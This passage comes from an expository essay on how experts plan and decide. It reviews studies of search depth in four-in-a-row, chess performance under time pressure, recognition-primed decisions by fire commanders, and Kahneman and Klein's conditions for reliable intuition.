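Planning depth is thus an inference from a player's moves, and it depends mainly on the model's probability of stopping.

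### How well does the model describe people?

Van Opheusden and colleagues first fitted the model to 40 people who played each other without a time limit. It correctly predicted about 41% of the moves not used in the fitting, far more than chance. Removing the search, the feature-based values or the missed features made its predictions worse. In another test, 30 people who knew the game watched short sequences of moves and judged whether humans or the model had played them. They were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

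Van Opheusden and colleagues also examined thinking times and eye movements, because a model that predicts people's moves might still be wrong about how they find them. They fitted the model to a player's moves alone and modified it to stop searching once more search was unlikely to change its decision. The size of its search then predicted how long the player would think about each move, with an average correlation of 0.35. In a smaller experiment with ten players, the squares the model visited in its search corresponded to those the players looked at, with a correlation of 0.54. The correspondence was closest for moves in the near future but detectable up to seven plies ahead.

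These results are evidence that people look ahead in this game, though the correlations are moderate. Eye movements alone would not be enough evidence, since familiar patterns can also draw a player's eyes to a square, as they did in the *Einstellung* experiments.

The search model also leaves much behaviour unexplained. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained neural networks on millions of games from a phone app to predict the next human move. The best network predicted 41.7% of moves in new games, compared with 34.9% for the search model, which in this study had one set of parameters for all players. The network is a policy network with no explicit search, so its accuracy can't prove that people search, although it may have learned to imitate the results of their search.

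Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma compared the two sets of predictions and found a fault in the search model. It sometimes failed to block an immediate threat because it had given the blocking move too low a value and pruned it. People rarely made this error. The model improved when they added a weight for such threats, but it still predicted less accurately than the network.

### What changes with practice

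In the main learning experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions, no more than two days apart. They gained about 90 Elo points between the first session and the last, which would raise the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 0.50 to about 0.63. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, or one ply in total. They also played slightly faster in later sessions, so the greater depth did not come from thinking longer.

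Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 points of the 90-point improvement to deeper planning and 46 to missing fewer features. They estimate that a slight decline in heuristic quality lowered the total by 6.6 points. These parts add up to about 75 points, which is within the ±26 margin on the estimate of 90. The difference between 36 and 46 is too small to establish that missing fewer features contributed more than planning. Players clearly improved in both ways, although the paper's title mentions only planning.

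The same features seem to matter for memory. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared 19 people from the learning experiment with 19 newcomers. Everyone viewed positions for ten seconds and then reconstructed them. The practised players reproduced features such as three in a row more accurately. In one position, they got the three pieces right 84% of the time, compared with 42% for the newcomers. The researchers suggest that practice sharpens players' perception of these features, which lets them evaluate more positions in the same time and look further ahead. If so, better recognition explains part of the gain in depth. Gobet and Simon had argued that looking ahead in chess depends on recognition in a similar way.

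Van Opheusden and colleagues used the phone app to check whether the results held outside the laboratory. They analysed 1,000 randomly chosen users who had played at least 100 games. As in the laboratory, planning depth rose and missed features declined, but the app users' heuristic quality also improved. They had started with a less accurate value function than the laboratory players (0.48, compared with 0.53), so they had more to learn about which features matter. The laboratory players may already have been close to the best accuracy their few simple features allowed.

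Chess has many useful features that a beginner would not notice. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect chess experts to know these features better, as well as to search further and miss less. The lack of improvement in heuristic quality over five laboratory sessions is therefore weak evidence about what years of practice do for a chess master.

In *Searching for answers*, a commentary on the study, Gobet and Waters (2023) accept that players searched more deeply as they improved. They think the study contributes to an important debate about recognition and search, though they describe the game as relatively simple. The study's most experienced laboratory players had a few hours of practice, so it shows how search changes early in learning, whereas De Groot compared people who had already played chess seriously for years.

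### Does more depth always help?

If planning depth measures how much a person calculates, it should increase when people have more time. Van Opheusden and colleagues tested this with another 30 players, who had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, depending on the game. Estimated depth was about 0.6 ply greater with 20 seconds than with 5, but the players did not play better.

The model's estimate of how often players missed features also rose, by about four percentage points. Players with more time may therefore have looked further ahead but overlooked more, so that the two effects cancelled out. It is unclear why people would overlook more when they have more time. The estimates of depth and missed features both come from fitting the same model to the same moves, and the experiment did not measure attention separately. The result is still a reason not to treat depth as a measure of skill.

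The absolute depths need even more caution. The model fits most players best with a depth of four to six plies, which is more than players reported or earlier studies of planning found. Van Opheusden and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. Random noise accumulates along a line, so the model plans the first few moves concretely and the later ones only loosely. The model also stops searching at random and often continues after its choice has settled, whereas people are better at stopping when further thought would not help.

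When the researchers gave the model a rule for stopping early, the estimated depth fell. They could not determine exactly when people stop from the moves alone, so they tried a range of rules, and depth increased with expertise under all of them. The link between strength and depth also appeared in every alternative model in which they could test it. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that players look further ahead with practice than it is for any specific estimate of how many plies they look ahead.

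### People who have never played before

Practice must build on whatever people do when they first encounter a game. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, using 121 games, almost all new to the participants. Most were variations on getting a certain number of pieces in a row, with different boards and rules. In some, for example, only diagonal lines counted, or the first player to complete a line lost.

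Their model, the Intuitive Gamer, looks only one ply ahead. It gives each legal move a score:

score = 2<sup>*n*₁</sup> + 2<sup>*n*₂</sup> + 2<sup>1−*ξ*</sup>

Here *n*₁ is the length of the longest line that the move would create and that could still win, plus 1 if the move wins immediately. The number *n*₂ is the corresponding length if the opponent moved there instead, minus 0.5 unless the opponent would win. The last term gives higher scores to squares nearer the centre, with *ξ* measuring distance from it. In a game that requires four in a row, extending your own line from two pieces to three adds 8 to the score, and preventing the opponent from doing so adds about 5.7. The model then chooses a move at random, with much higher probabilities for moves with higher scores.

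Collins and colleagues had 302 people play 40 of the new games, as well as tic-tac-toe, once each. They compared the Intuitive Gamer with a model that moved at random and with an "Expert Gamer", a version of the four-in-a-row model that searches about five plies deep. Across 9,892 moves, the Intuitive Gamer predicted people's choices best. In a mixture of the three models, its estimated share was more than half in 32 of the 41 games and for 243 of the 302 players.

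People seem to reason in a similar way before they have played a game. Another 238 participants read a game's rules and estimated how likely each outcome was. The Intuitive Gamer made its estimates by simulating a few games against itself, and they explained 81% of the variance in people's average judgments, compared with 65% for the Expert Gamer. Simulating about six games per person best matched how much people's judgments varied. This small number of simulations is the "fast" in the paper's title, and "flat" refers to looking only one ply ahead.

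The Intuitive Gamer did less well on tic-tac-toe, which most people already know, and on games where completing a line loses. Models that searched further did about as well as the Intuitive Gamer towards the end of a game, when fewer legal moves remain and looking ahead is easier. The Expert Gamer also evaluates the whole board, while the Intuitive Gamer considers only the effect of a single move, so the comparison of moves does not isolate the effect of search depth. Collins and colleagues have not yet checked how well the Expert Gamer describes human experts.

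Van Opheusden and colleagues' model put players at about five plies in their first session, so the two studies can't be combined to show that people start at one ply and reach five or six with practice. Those players may have learned to look further ahead during half an hour of play, or the two models may measure depth differently. Finding out would require fitting the same model to people's first game and to the games that follow.

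## How well do experts play with little time to think?

We can know how far ahead players look without knowing how much worse they would play if they couldn't look ahead. One way to find out is to give them less time to think, which should hinder search much more than recognition. Strong players should then play much worse in fast games if their strength comes mainly from search, but only slightly worse if it comes mainly from recognition.

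Players in serious tournaments have about three minutes per move on average. In blitz chess, each player typically has five minutes for the whole game, or 7.5 seconds per move if the game lasts 40 moves.

In 1988, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared blitz games with slower games (90 minutes for 40 moves) played by three masters and three Class B players, who are ordinary club players. Strong players graded the quality of the moves. The Class B players chose worse moves in blitz, but the masters did not. However, *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) points out that the grades for the slower games did not distinguish the two groups, although masters should beat Class B players almost every time. Grades that don't show such a large difference in skill could easily fail to show a decline in the masters' play too.

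### Kasparov against whole teams

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of recognition processes and look-ahead search*, used the results of games to avoid the problem of grading moves. They looked at matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a team of four to eight masters and grandmasters at once. He had about three minutes for each round of moves, or 22 to 45 seconds per board, while each opponent had only one game to think about.

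Gobet and Simon calculated the playing strength that Kasparov's score in each match represented:

performance = average rating of opponents + 400 × (wins − losses) / games

In their example, the opponents' average rating is 2,450 and the player wins three more games than he loses out of six, which gives 2,450 + 400 × 3/6 = 2,650. Four wins, a draw and a loss would produce this result. That is a score of 0.75 per game, almost exactly what the standard Elo formula predicts for a player rated 200 points above his opponents.

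Kasparov's performance was often less than 100 points below his tournament rating of about 2,750. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition plays a much larger part than looking ahead in chess skill at this level. Gobet later added four more matches in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (2003) and gave a corrected median of 2,682, about 68 points below Kasparov's tournament rating. A player 68 points weaker than his opponent should score about 0.40 per game.

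Whether such a loss is small depends on the comparison. Gobet and Charness (2006), in *Expertise in chess*, say that Kasparov still performed like one of the world's six or so best players. Critics cited by Vidulich and Tsang use an earlier figure for his performance, 2,646, and note that a player with that rating would rank around 60th. The rankings refer to different years, and many more players had very high ratings by the time of the second.

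The estimate is also imprecise. The middle half of Kasparov's match performances spanned 203.5 points, which is not surprising with so few games in each match. If the player in Gobet and Simon's example had lost one of the games he won, his performance would have fallen from 2,650 to 2,517.

Kasparov had also prepared for each opponent, so he could play some moves from analysis he had done at home. He could divide his three minutes unevenly, answering at once on the easy boards and thinking for a minute or more on a hard one. But in one respect these matches are a stricter test than ordinary fast games, because chess players normally think while their opponents are thinking, and Kasparov spent much of that time at other boards.

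### How many more mistakes do grandmasters make?

Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a computer to find mistakes in the games of top grandmasters. They compared rapid and blindfold games from six years of a tournament in Monaco with classical games between the same players. Players had about three minutes per move in the classical games, but less than 30 seconds on average in the rapid games and about the same in the blindfold games. Chabris and Hearst generally counted a move as a blunder if the program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best move.

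The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. Classical games had reliably fewer blunders than either of the others, but the difference between rapid and blindfold games was not statistically reliable. Stricter definitions of a blunder, up to a loss of nine pawns, gave the same pattern. Chabris and Hearst called the effect of speed "definite and substantial" and took it as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon or Gobet and Simon had claimed.

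Gobet read the same numbers as support for recognition. The players had less than a sixth as much time, but they made only 36.5% more blunders, and the share of moves that were blunders rose by only 0.183 percentage points. He argued that if search were the key to skill, losing so much of it should have hurt their play more. He also objected that the program detected only gross errors, while top players often lose through an accumulation of small ones. Chabris and Hearst had also treated every move as independent in their statistics, although a few careless players might have made most of the blunders.

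At these rates, a grandmaster playing 40-move games would blunder about once every five classical games, or once every three and a half rapid games. The difference would be noticeable in a tournament, but blunders would still be rare in rapid games.

However, Gobet's argument about search is weaker than it looks. He assumed that players examine positions in proportion to their time, but the number of positions grows exponentially with depth. Gobet and Charness say that masters can narrow the plausible moves to three or four at each point. If a player examines four at every ply, cutting the number of positions to a sixth shortens the search by only about 1.3 plies. So a theory that attributes skill to search could also predict a moderate loss. Gobet conceded that without exact predictions, or data on how often weaker players blunder, nobody could say whether the increase was large.

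Vidulich and Tsang's study meets some of these objections. They compared how 20 grandmasters played in a standard tournament and a blitz tournament held in the same Dutch town in 1998 and 1999. Each of the 104 standard games in their sample had a matching blitz game between the same two players. The program Fritz compared every move it evaluated with the best alternative, and Vidulich and Tsang counted small mistakes as well as large ones.

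| | Standard games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
| Average time allowed per move | 3 minutes | 7.5 seconds |
| Moves for which Fritz found a better one | 20% | 27% |
| Average cost of such a move, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Average cost over all moves, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| The same average for winners | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| The same average for losers | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Eighteen of the 20 players did worse in blitz, so the result is not due to a few careless grandmasters. The table also gives a rough answer to Gobet's question about size. The average grandmaster gave away 0.38 pawns per move in blitz, about the same as the losers of standard games (0.39). At this level, then, having less time reduced accuracy by about as much as the difference between an average standard game and a lost one.

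Vidulich and Tsang conclude that intuition cannot be the primary basis of expertise, but grandmasters rarely need three minutes to find a good move. In blitz, the chess engine Fritz found nothing better than the grandmaster's move 73% of the time, only seven percentage points less often than in standard games. This figure does not measure how much grandmasters rely on recognition, because some of those moves were surely obvious to anyone.

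### Do the same players win at blitz?

Even if all players need time to play well, the better ones might still be better mainly because they recognize more. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, examined differences in skill between players in three samples of blitz tournaments. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' overall ratings (a correlation of 0.9), although blitz allows less than 5% of the normal time. In the sample with the weakest relationship, the figure was 64%, according to Vidulich and Tsang.

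The correlation doesn't measure how much strength players lose in blitz. If everyone played 300 points worse, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. It also doesn't prove that recognition produces the ranking, because players who search well in three minutes may also search well in seven seconds. Burns, who thought search was "undoubtedly important", therefore tested a second prediction. If blitz restricts search, it should narrow the gaps between players, but less so among strong players if they depend less on search. His data supported both parts.

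Van Harreveld and colleagues concluded instead, in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. They found that rating differences predicted results less well when players had less time, both in games on an online server and in world championship matches. But fast games also contain more mistakes, and some of these are due to luck. More luck would make ratings less predictive even if recognition and search contributed to skill in the same proportions as in slower games.

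Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, gave players much less opportunity to search. Their 63 participants ranged from candidate masters to some of the best players in the world. They saw each position for five seconds and then judged it on a seven-step scale, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. Players' chess ratings accounted for 44% of the variance in how far their judgments were from a chess program's. Stronger players did not take longer to answer, so extra thinking time cannot explain their greater accuracy.

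The judgments were fairly rough. World-class players were wrong by 1.17 steps on average and candidate masters by 1.58. The experiment used equal numbers of positions for all seven steps, so a person who answered "equal" every time would have been wrong by 1.71. Five seconds were enough to reveal differences in skill, but candidate masters judged who was winning only slightly better than someone who had not seen the board. With all groups combined, players also made larger errors in positions with more pieces. Chassy and colleagues take this as evidence that even an intuitive impression of the whole board builds up from smaller parts.

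### The first idea and the final choice

In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) studied what players do with extra time on a particular move, which comparing two kinds of game cannot show. Players had five minutes for each tactical position and thought aloud, and the researchers compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. The stronger group had an average rating of 2,194 and the weaker group 1,836.

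Both groups' final moves were better than their first ideas, especially in difficult positions. Players ended up with the first move they had mentioned 45% of the time. Vidulich and Tsang give the breakdown:

| | Easy positions | Difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger players kept their first move | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker players kept their first move | 50% | 25% |

In easy positions, the stronger players kept their first idea more often than the weaker players did. In difficult ones, both groups replaced it about three-quarters of the time. A player can keep a bad move or reject a good one, so these percentages have to be read alongside the evidence on move quality. Together, they are evidence against the idea that experts play the first move they think of, at least when the tactics are hard. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) found that, among players asked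 for both a quick choice and a considered one, the less skilled had more trouble in tactical positions than in strategic ones, particularly under time pressure.

Chassy and colleagues object that the first move a player mentions may not be intuitive. In earlier think-aloud experiments, the orientation phase alone took two or three minutes on average. This is a good reason not to use the first move as a measure of recognition. But it does not undermine the finding that more thinking helped, because a first move that already reflects some thought leaves less room for improvement.

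Chassy and colleagues also point out that move quality in Moxley and colleagues' study was only weakly related to skill. The first move accounted for 7.8% of the variance in rating and the final move for 15.2%, which is about half the figure in Gobet's Swiss sample. Still, the final move was more closely related to skill than the first, as one would expect if stronger players also deliberate better.

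### Where players spend their time

Players under time pressure can still spend longer on some moves than on others. Chang and Lane found that even in five-minute games, players rated around 2,350 took much longer over selected moves, sometimes more than a minute and a half. They blundered less than players rated around 1,650, and their blunders tended to require deeper calculation to avoid.

Vidulich and Tsang's second study covers 11 world chess championship matches, in which players had 150 minutes for their first 40 moves. They averaged more than six minutes per move between moves 11 and 20, but less than two minutes just before the deadline at move 40. Moves that took less than a minute were generally better than slower ones, but just before the deadline they were worse. Quick moves were also worse when players had five minutes or less left than when they had more.

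This helps to explain why behavioural economists found that faster moves in professional chess are better on average, even after they allowed for time pressure and the computational complexity of the position, according to Neuroscience News. A position that is complex for a computer may be familiar to a grandmaster, and vice versa. Players will move quickly when they know what to do and think longer when they don't, so their slow moves will include most of the difficult ones, and the result need not mean that thinking is harmful. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), which also compares chess players' moves with a computer's, offers a similar explanation, that experts quickly sense both the best continuation and the critical positions that need more time.

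Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, measured how much thinking could pay. They had the chess engine Stockfish choose a move after looking one ply ahead and again after looking 15 plies ahead, and compared the two moves by their estimated chances of winning:

value of computation = *U*(move after deep search) − *U*(move after shallow search)

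Here *U* is the chance of winning according to the deep search. If both searches choose the same move, the value of thinking is 0. If the deep search finds a move that wins 15 percentage points more often, the value is 0.15.

In an earlier study, Russek and others found that online players think longer where this value is higher, and that the relationship is stronger among better players. Kuperwajs and colleagues studied how this relationship changes with the time available. They picked two positions that had occurred thousands of times in online games, one with a value of zero and the other about 0.15. Players in games with more generous time limits spent more time on both positions, but the increase was much larger in the second. The extra time improved their moves only in the second position, whereas in the four-in-a-row experiment players with more time played no better.

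In the second position, the weaker players increased their thinking time most, and their moves improved most. The stronger players already chose good moves in the fastest games. This does not contradict the earlier study, because Stockfish's one-ply search is a poor guide to what a strong player sees at a glance. An expert may recognize a move that a club player must work out, so in the same position more thinking can help the club player but not the expert. Two positions are also too few to establish how strong players allocate their time in general.

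Players don't always spend the most time on the decisions that matter most. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that online blitz players rated at least 2,000 thought longest when the engine's evaluations of the best moves differed by about a tenth of a pawn. Choosing the worse of two such moves does very little harm. Players seem to respond to their own uncertainty, which is only partly related to how much harm a mistake would do.

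### What can a fast game rule out?

Even very fast games leave some room for search. Gobet and Charness cite an estimate that moderately skilled players generate about four moves per minute when analysing, which would allow Kasparov only one to three per board in each round. But SEARCH, Gobet's computer model, takes two seconds to carry out a move mentally. At that rate Kasparov could have examined 11 to 22 moves, and a blitz player three or four. Examining a few moves in the right line may be enough to notice that an attractive sacrifice fails. Players can also save time for such checks by playing easy moves quickly, or do the checks while the opponent is thinking.

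Having less time to think reduces recognition as well as search. Chunking theory therefore predicts that time pressure will cause some loss in performance, since recognition also guides look-ahead. Vidulich and Tsang, by contrast, assume that time pressure would hardly affect expertise if intuition were its main basis. In a simulation of a grandmaster's look-ahead, the SEARCH model generated 85% of the moves from chunks and templates and the rest from slower heuristics. These figures are the model's predictions, not measurements of a person, but they illustrate why time pressure cannot remove one process and leave the other intact.

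Recognition may also develop as a player thinks. Schultetus and Charness extended Holding and Reynolds's experiment by testing players' memory a second time, after they had chosen a move. On the second test, unlike the first, stronger players remembered the positions better than weaker players. According to Gobet and Charness, Schultetus and Charness favour the explanation that the players had formed new patterns while working on the problem.

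A fast game tests how much search a player needs now, which may be much less than the player needed to become so strong. Someone who has analysed an opening for years can play it quickly because practice has stored the results of that analysis. For example, if Kasparov spent an hour finding a move while preparing for the team matches, he would have needed only seconds to play it at the board, and it would have counted in Gobet and Simon's calculation as a success achieved with little time to think.

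## How do experts outside chess decide, and when is their intuition reliable?

Chess players can choose a slower game, but fire commanders usually have to decide quickly because the fire grows while they think. When the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied these commanders, most said they had considered only one course of action. Klein had expected the time pressure to make them compare just two, which he and his colleagues had considered a radical hypothesis.

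### What the fire commanders reported

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers who had fought fires for 23 years on average. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went through it again and asked what the officer had seen, known and wanted at each moment. They marked a decision point wherever the officer could have acted differently, and found 156 in 32 incidents. The officers made about 78% of these decisions in less than a minute.

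| How the officer decided | Decision points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the situation and the action that went with it | 127 | 81% |
| Compared two or more options | 18 | 12% |
| Worked out a new option for an unfamiliar situation | 11 | 7% |

Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a single fire at an oil pumping station, where a tank had ruptured, sending up a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. The fire companies of six small towns had never seen anything like it. They argued for two days about what to do, spent the third day planning and needed a week to contain the fire. They succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had experience with such fires and saw at once what was needed. This suggests that people compare options when they recognize none, although Klein and colleagues note that the companies may have deliberated partly because they were deciding as a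 group. Excluding this fire, officers compared options at only ten of 134 decision points, or 7%.

Klein and colleagues explained these results with the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, a commander's memories of many similar fires merge into prototypes, which combine the general features of a type of fire with room for specific details, much like a chess player's templates. When a situation matches a prototype, the commander knows what to do and what to expect. For example, if a hose is reaching the source of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. Commanders seldom thought of one particular earlier fire. The interviewers asked about this specifically and found only three cases. In one, a commander saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered an earlier fire in which a billboard had collapsed, and moved the crowd back.

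### From recognition to mental simulation

Klein later distinguished three variants of the model. In the simplest, the situation is familiar and the action obvious. For example, one officer sent a crew with a hose through the front of a burning house. Breaking the back windows and spraying from there might have been quicker, but it would have driven the fire further into the house. He had not considered this option until the interviewers asked.

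If the situation is unclear, the commander has to diagnose it first. In an apartment building, an officer found flames rising through a laundry chute and sent a hose to the second floor to stop them from above. Later he saw smoke coming from under the roof at the front. He used mental simulation to work backwards from what he could see to its likely cause, picturing how the fire must have climbed the chute to the fourth floor, hit the ceiling and spread along the hall. Once he had this diagnosis, he knew what to do. The fire was evidently beyond his crew's control, so he called for more firefighters and turned to getting people out.

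In the third variant, the commander understands the situation but doubts whether an action will work, so imagines carrying it out before giving the order. Klein and colleagues describe the rescue of a woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, semi-conscious, from the supports of a sign. Two firefighters had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs, and the commander had to find a way to secure her.

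He first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. The woman was face down, and when he imagined turning her over, he saw that it would endanger her and his crew. Fastening the harness from behind would strain her back, so he rejected that too and thought of a rescue strap, which had the same drawbacks. Next he looked for another way to use the strap, but could think of none simple enough to explain to his crew. Finally he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It has one buckle and fastens easily from behind, so he ordered the crew to use it. He had gone through all four options in less than a minute.

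The woman was slender, and she slipped through the ladder belt, which was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realized only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Firefighters no longer regard ropes as a main rescue tool, and he hadn't thought of using one. He had ruled out two bad options by simulating them, but he didn't foresee that the belt would be too big, and he couldn't test an option he hadn't thought of.

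### How this differs from tree search

The commander on the overpass did look ahead a little, but he judged only whether each option would work, without comparing the options to find the best. He would have stopped at the harness if he had thought it would work. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called accepting the first option that is good enough "satisficing".

AlphaZero's tree search, by contrast, keeps several moves under consideration and can return to a neglected one when the favorite begins to look worse. It also explores several continuations from each position, while the commander imagined one course of events for each piece of equipment. Vendrov's standard depends on the number of candidates, so considering four options in a minute barely counts as search.

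Klein and colleagues compare the commanders' method with the progressive deepening that de Groot observed in chess players. But de Groot's players also went back and forth between options, which the commanders rarely did.

A commander who checks one option at a time always has something ready to do, and saves effort if good options come to mind early. If each option independently has a probability *p* of passing the commander's test, the commander needs an average of 1/*p* simulations, which is 1.25 if *p* is 0.8 but five if *p* is 0.2. The model therefore depends heavily on the claim that an expert's first option is usually good.

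### Why the interviews cannot settle the matter

Klein and colleagues studied how officers made decisions, not whether the decisions were correct. They had no inexperienced officers for comparison, and some of the incidents they studied had ended badly. So the interviews can't show that the first option an officer considered was usually a good one.

The officers' accounts are also imperfect evidence of how they decided. Four of the incidents had happened more than five years earlier. Even with a fresh memory, an officer may not have noticed a comparison that lasted a fraction of a second. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often report their own mental processes wrongly. Klein and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking what the officers had seen and thought at a given moment, and not only why they had acted. The researchers also looked for signs of deliberation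 before suggesting any other explanation, so the officers were probably not just telling them what they wanted to hear.

A harder problem is how to count decision points. The officers rarely felt that they had made a decision, so the interviewers had to ask what else was possible, and sometimes suggested options that only a novice would consider. Each one added this way lowers the share of decision points at which officers compared options. If the interviewers had counted only the moments when an officer was aware of an alternative, that share would have been much higher than 12%. Klein and colleagues also did not measure whether two people would code the same interview alike, because coding one incident took three to seven hours. They presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

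Researchers have since reported the same pattern in other fields, including military command and managing offshore oil installations. The pattern is therefore less likely to be unique to firefighters, but studies that rely on similar interviews have the same weaknesses.

### Is the first option usually good?

In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) tested Klein's model in the laboratory, with chess players instead of fire commanders. They recorded the options in the order players named them and had experts grade each one. Chess suits this method because strong players and computer programs can judge any move.

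In *Take The First* (2003), Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab had team handball players watch scenes of an attack, name things the player with the ball could do, and then choose the option they thought best. The title refers to the heuristic of choosing one of the first options that come to mind, which applies in familiar situations where people have to think of the options themselves. It should work if experience brings the better options to mind earlier.

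Hepler (2008), in *Decision-Making in Sport*, reports that the handball players' final choice was their first option about 60% of the time, and that earlier options were better on average than later ones. Raab and Johnson (2007) found both results again in a two-year follow-up with eye tracking, *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies*. But Hepler points out that the players didn't have to say the first thing they thought of. They may have considered several options silently and named the best one first, in which case the results would be weak evidence about intuition.

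Hepler's own experiment used basketball scenes and 72 participants. They followed the heuristic on 70% of trials, and the options they named earlier were again better. Following the heuristic made people faster and more confident but did not improve their decisions, and they would not have done better on average by naming only one option. In *When to blink and when to think*, an experiment with 54 handball players, those who preferred to decide intuitively chose faster and better. The experts were also the most intuitive, so the better choices may have come from their skill rather than their preference.

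In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) made it harder for players to think before they answered. The 92 players, whose average rating was below 2,000, had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add other candidates and four minutes to settle on the best. Their first moves were not reliably better than their second, third or fourth. They kept their first move in 37.3% of cases, compared with 45% in Moxley and colleagues' experiment.

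Raab and colleagues were repeating an experiment in which Medvegy and colleagues tested 34 players, including grandmasters, and found that the moves they named did get worse from the first to the third. Raab and colleagues conclude that taking the first option becomes reliable only at a high level of expertise. Their conclusion is plausible, but they used only four positions, some with several good moves, which makes a difference in quality harder to detect. They had also expected stronger players to name fewer moves, but in the two tactical positions stronger players named more.

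How often people keep their first option is a poor test of Klein's model, which requires only that the first option is usually good enough to act on. The handball and basketball results give this some support, while the chess results suggest that the quality of first options depends on the person's skill.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Klein admired expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how it fails. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as confident about each new candidate.

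The two men set out to explore their differences in Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), and found that they mostly agreed. They adopt Simon's view that skilled intuition is simply recognition. For such an intuition to be reliable, two conditions have to hold:

- The environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between cues that a person could identify and later events or the results of actions.
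- The person must have had enough opportunity to learn these relationships, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

An environment can have high validity even when its outcomes are uncertain. A skilled poker player loses many hands, but good bets still pay off more often than bad ones.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions when they look for infections. Sick infants show early signs, and a nurse sees many infants and soon learns which of them were ill. According to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied 22 nurses, who had 13 years of experience on average, and found that they could detect life-threatening infections before doing blood tests. At first the nurses could not explain how, but when asked detailed questions about particular cases, they described a range of cues, some of them absent from the medical literature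 and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings. These findings are good evidence that useful cues exist, but they don't show how often the nurses suspected an infection in a healthy infant.

Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition. Philip Tetlock studied experts' forecasts for about fifteen years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. The experts were highly educated and experienced, but history depends on too many small events, and feedback on a long-term forecast arrives late and is hard to interpret.

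Clinical psychology and medicine provide more data on tasks with weak cues. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly from these fields, that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no clear difference in the other 65. The formulas were often wrong too. Kahneman and Klein think they did better because they are better at finding weak cues and always apply them in the same way, not because the experts were incompetent.

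An experiment by Lewis Goldberg shows how much consistency matters. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from the 11 scores of a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he then fitted a model of this kind:

judgment = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₁*x*₁₁ + *e*

The *x*'s are a patient's test scores, the *w*'s are the weights the clinician seemed to give them, and *e* is whatever the weights do not explain. Goldberg left out *e* and used the rest to judge new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. All the information about diagnosis in each model came from its clinician's own judgments, so the clinicians must have lost accuracy by applying their knowledge inconsistently.

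### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein argue that experts can't tell by feel which of their intuitions to trust, because intuitions based on skill and those based on a crude heuristic come to mind in the same way. In their example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at the most selective American universities got this wrong, as did about 90% at some others.

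Experts are better at noticing when something is unusual. One fire officer Klein studied led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was very hot but strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit any fire he knew.

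People can also be expert at one part of their job and not another. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well but be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think this is true of most professions. A person's general reputation is therefore a weak reason to trust a particular judgment, and the two conditions have to be checked for each task.

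Quick feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he was predicting, and each case made his intuition seem better.

The two conditions are sensible but hard to apply in advance. Kahneman and Klein give no measure of how regular an environment must be or how much practice is enough, and they admit that validity can be difficult to determine. They infer that long-term political forecasting is nearly impossible partly from experts' failure at it. If failure is the main evidence that an environment lacks regularities, the first condition can explain the failure only after it happens.

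### What the conditions mean for a network

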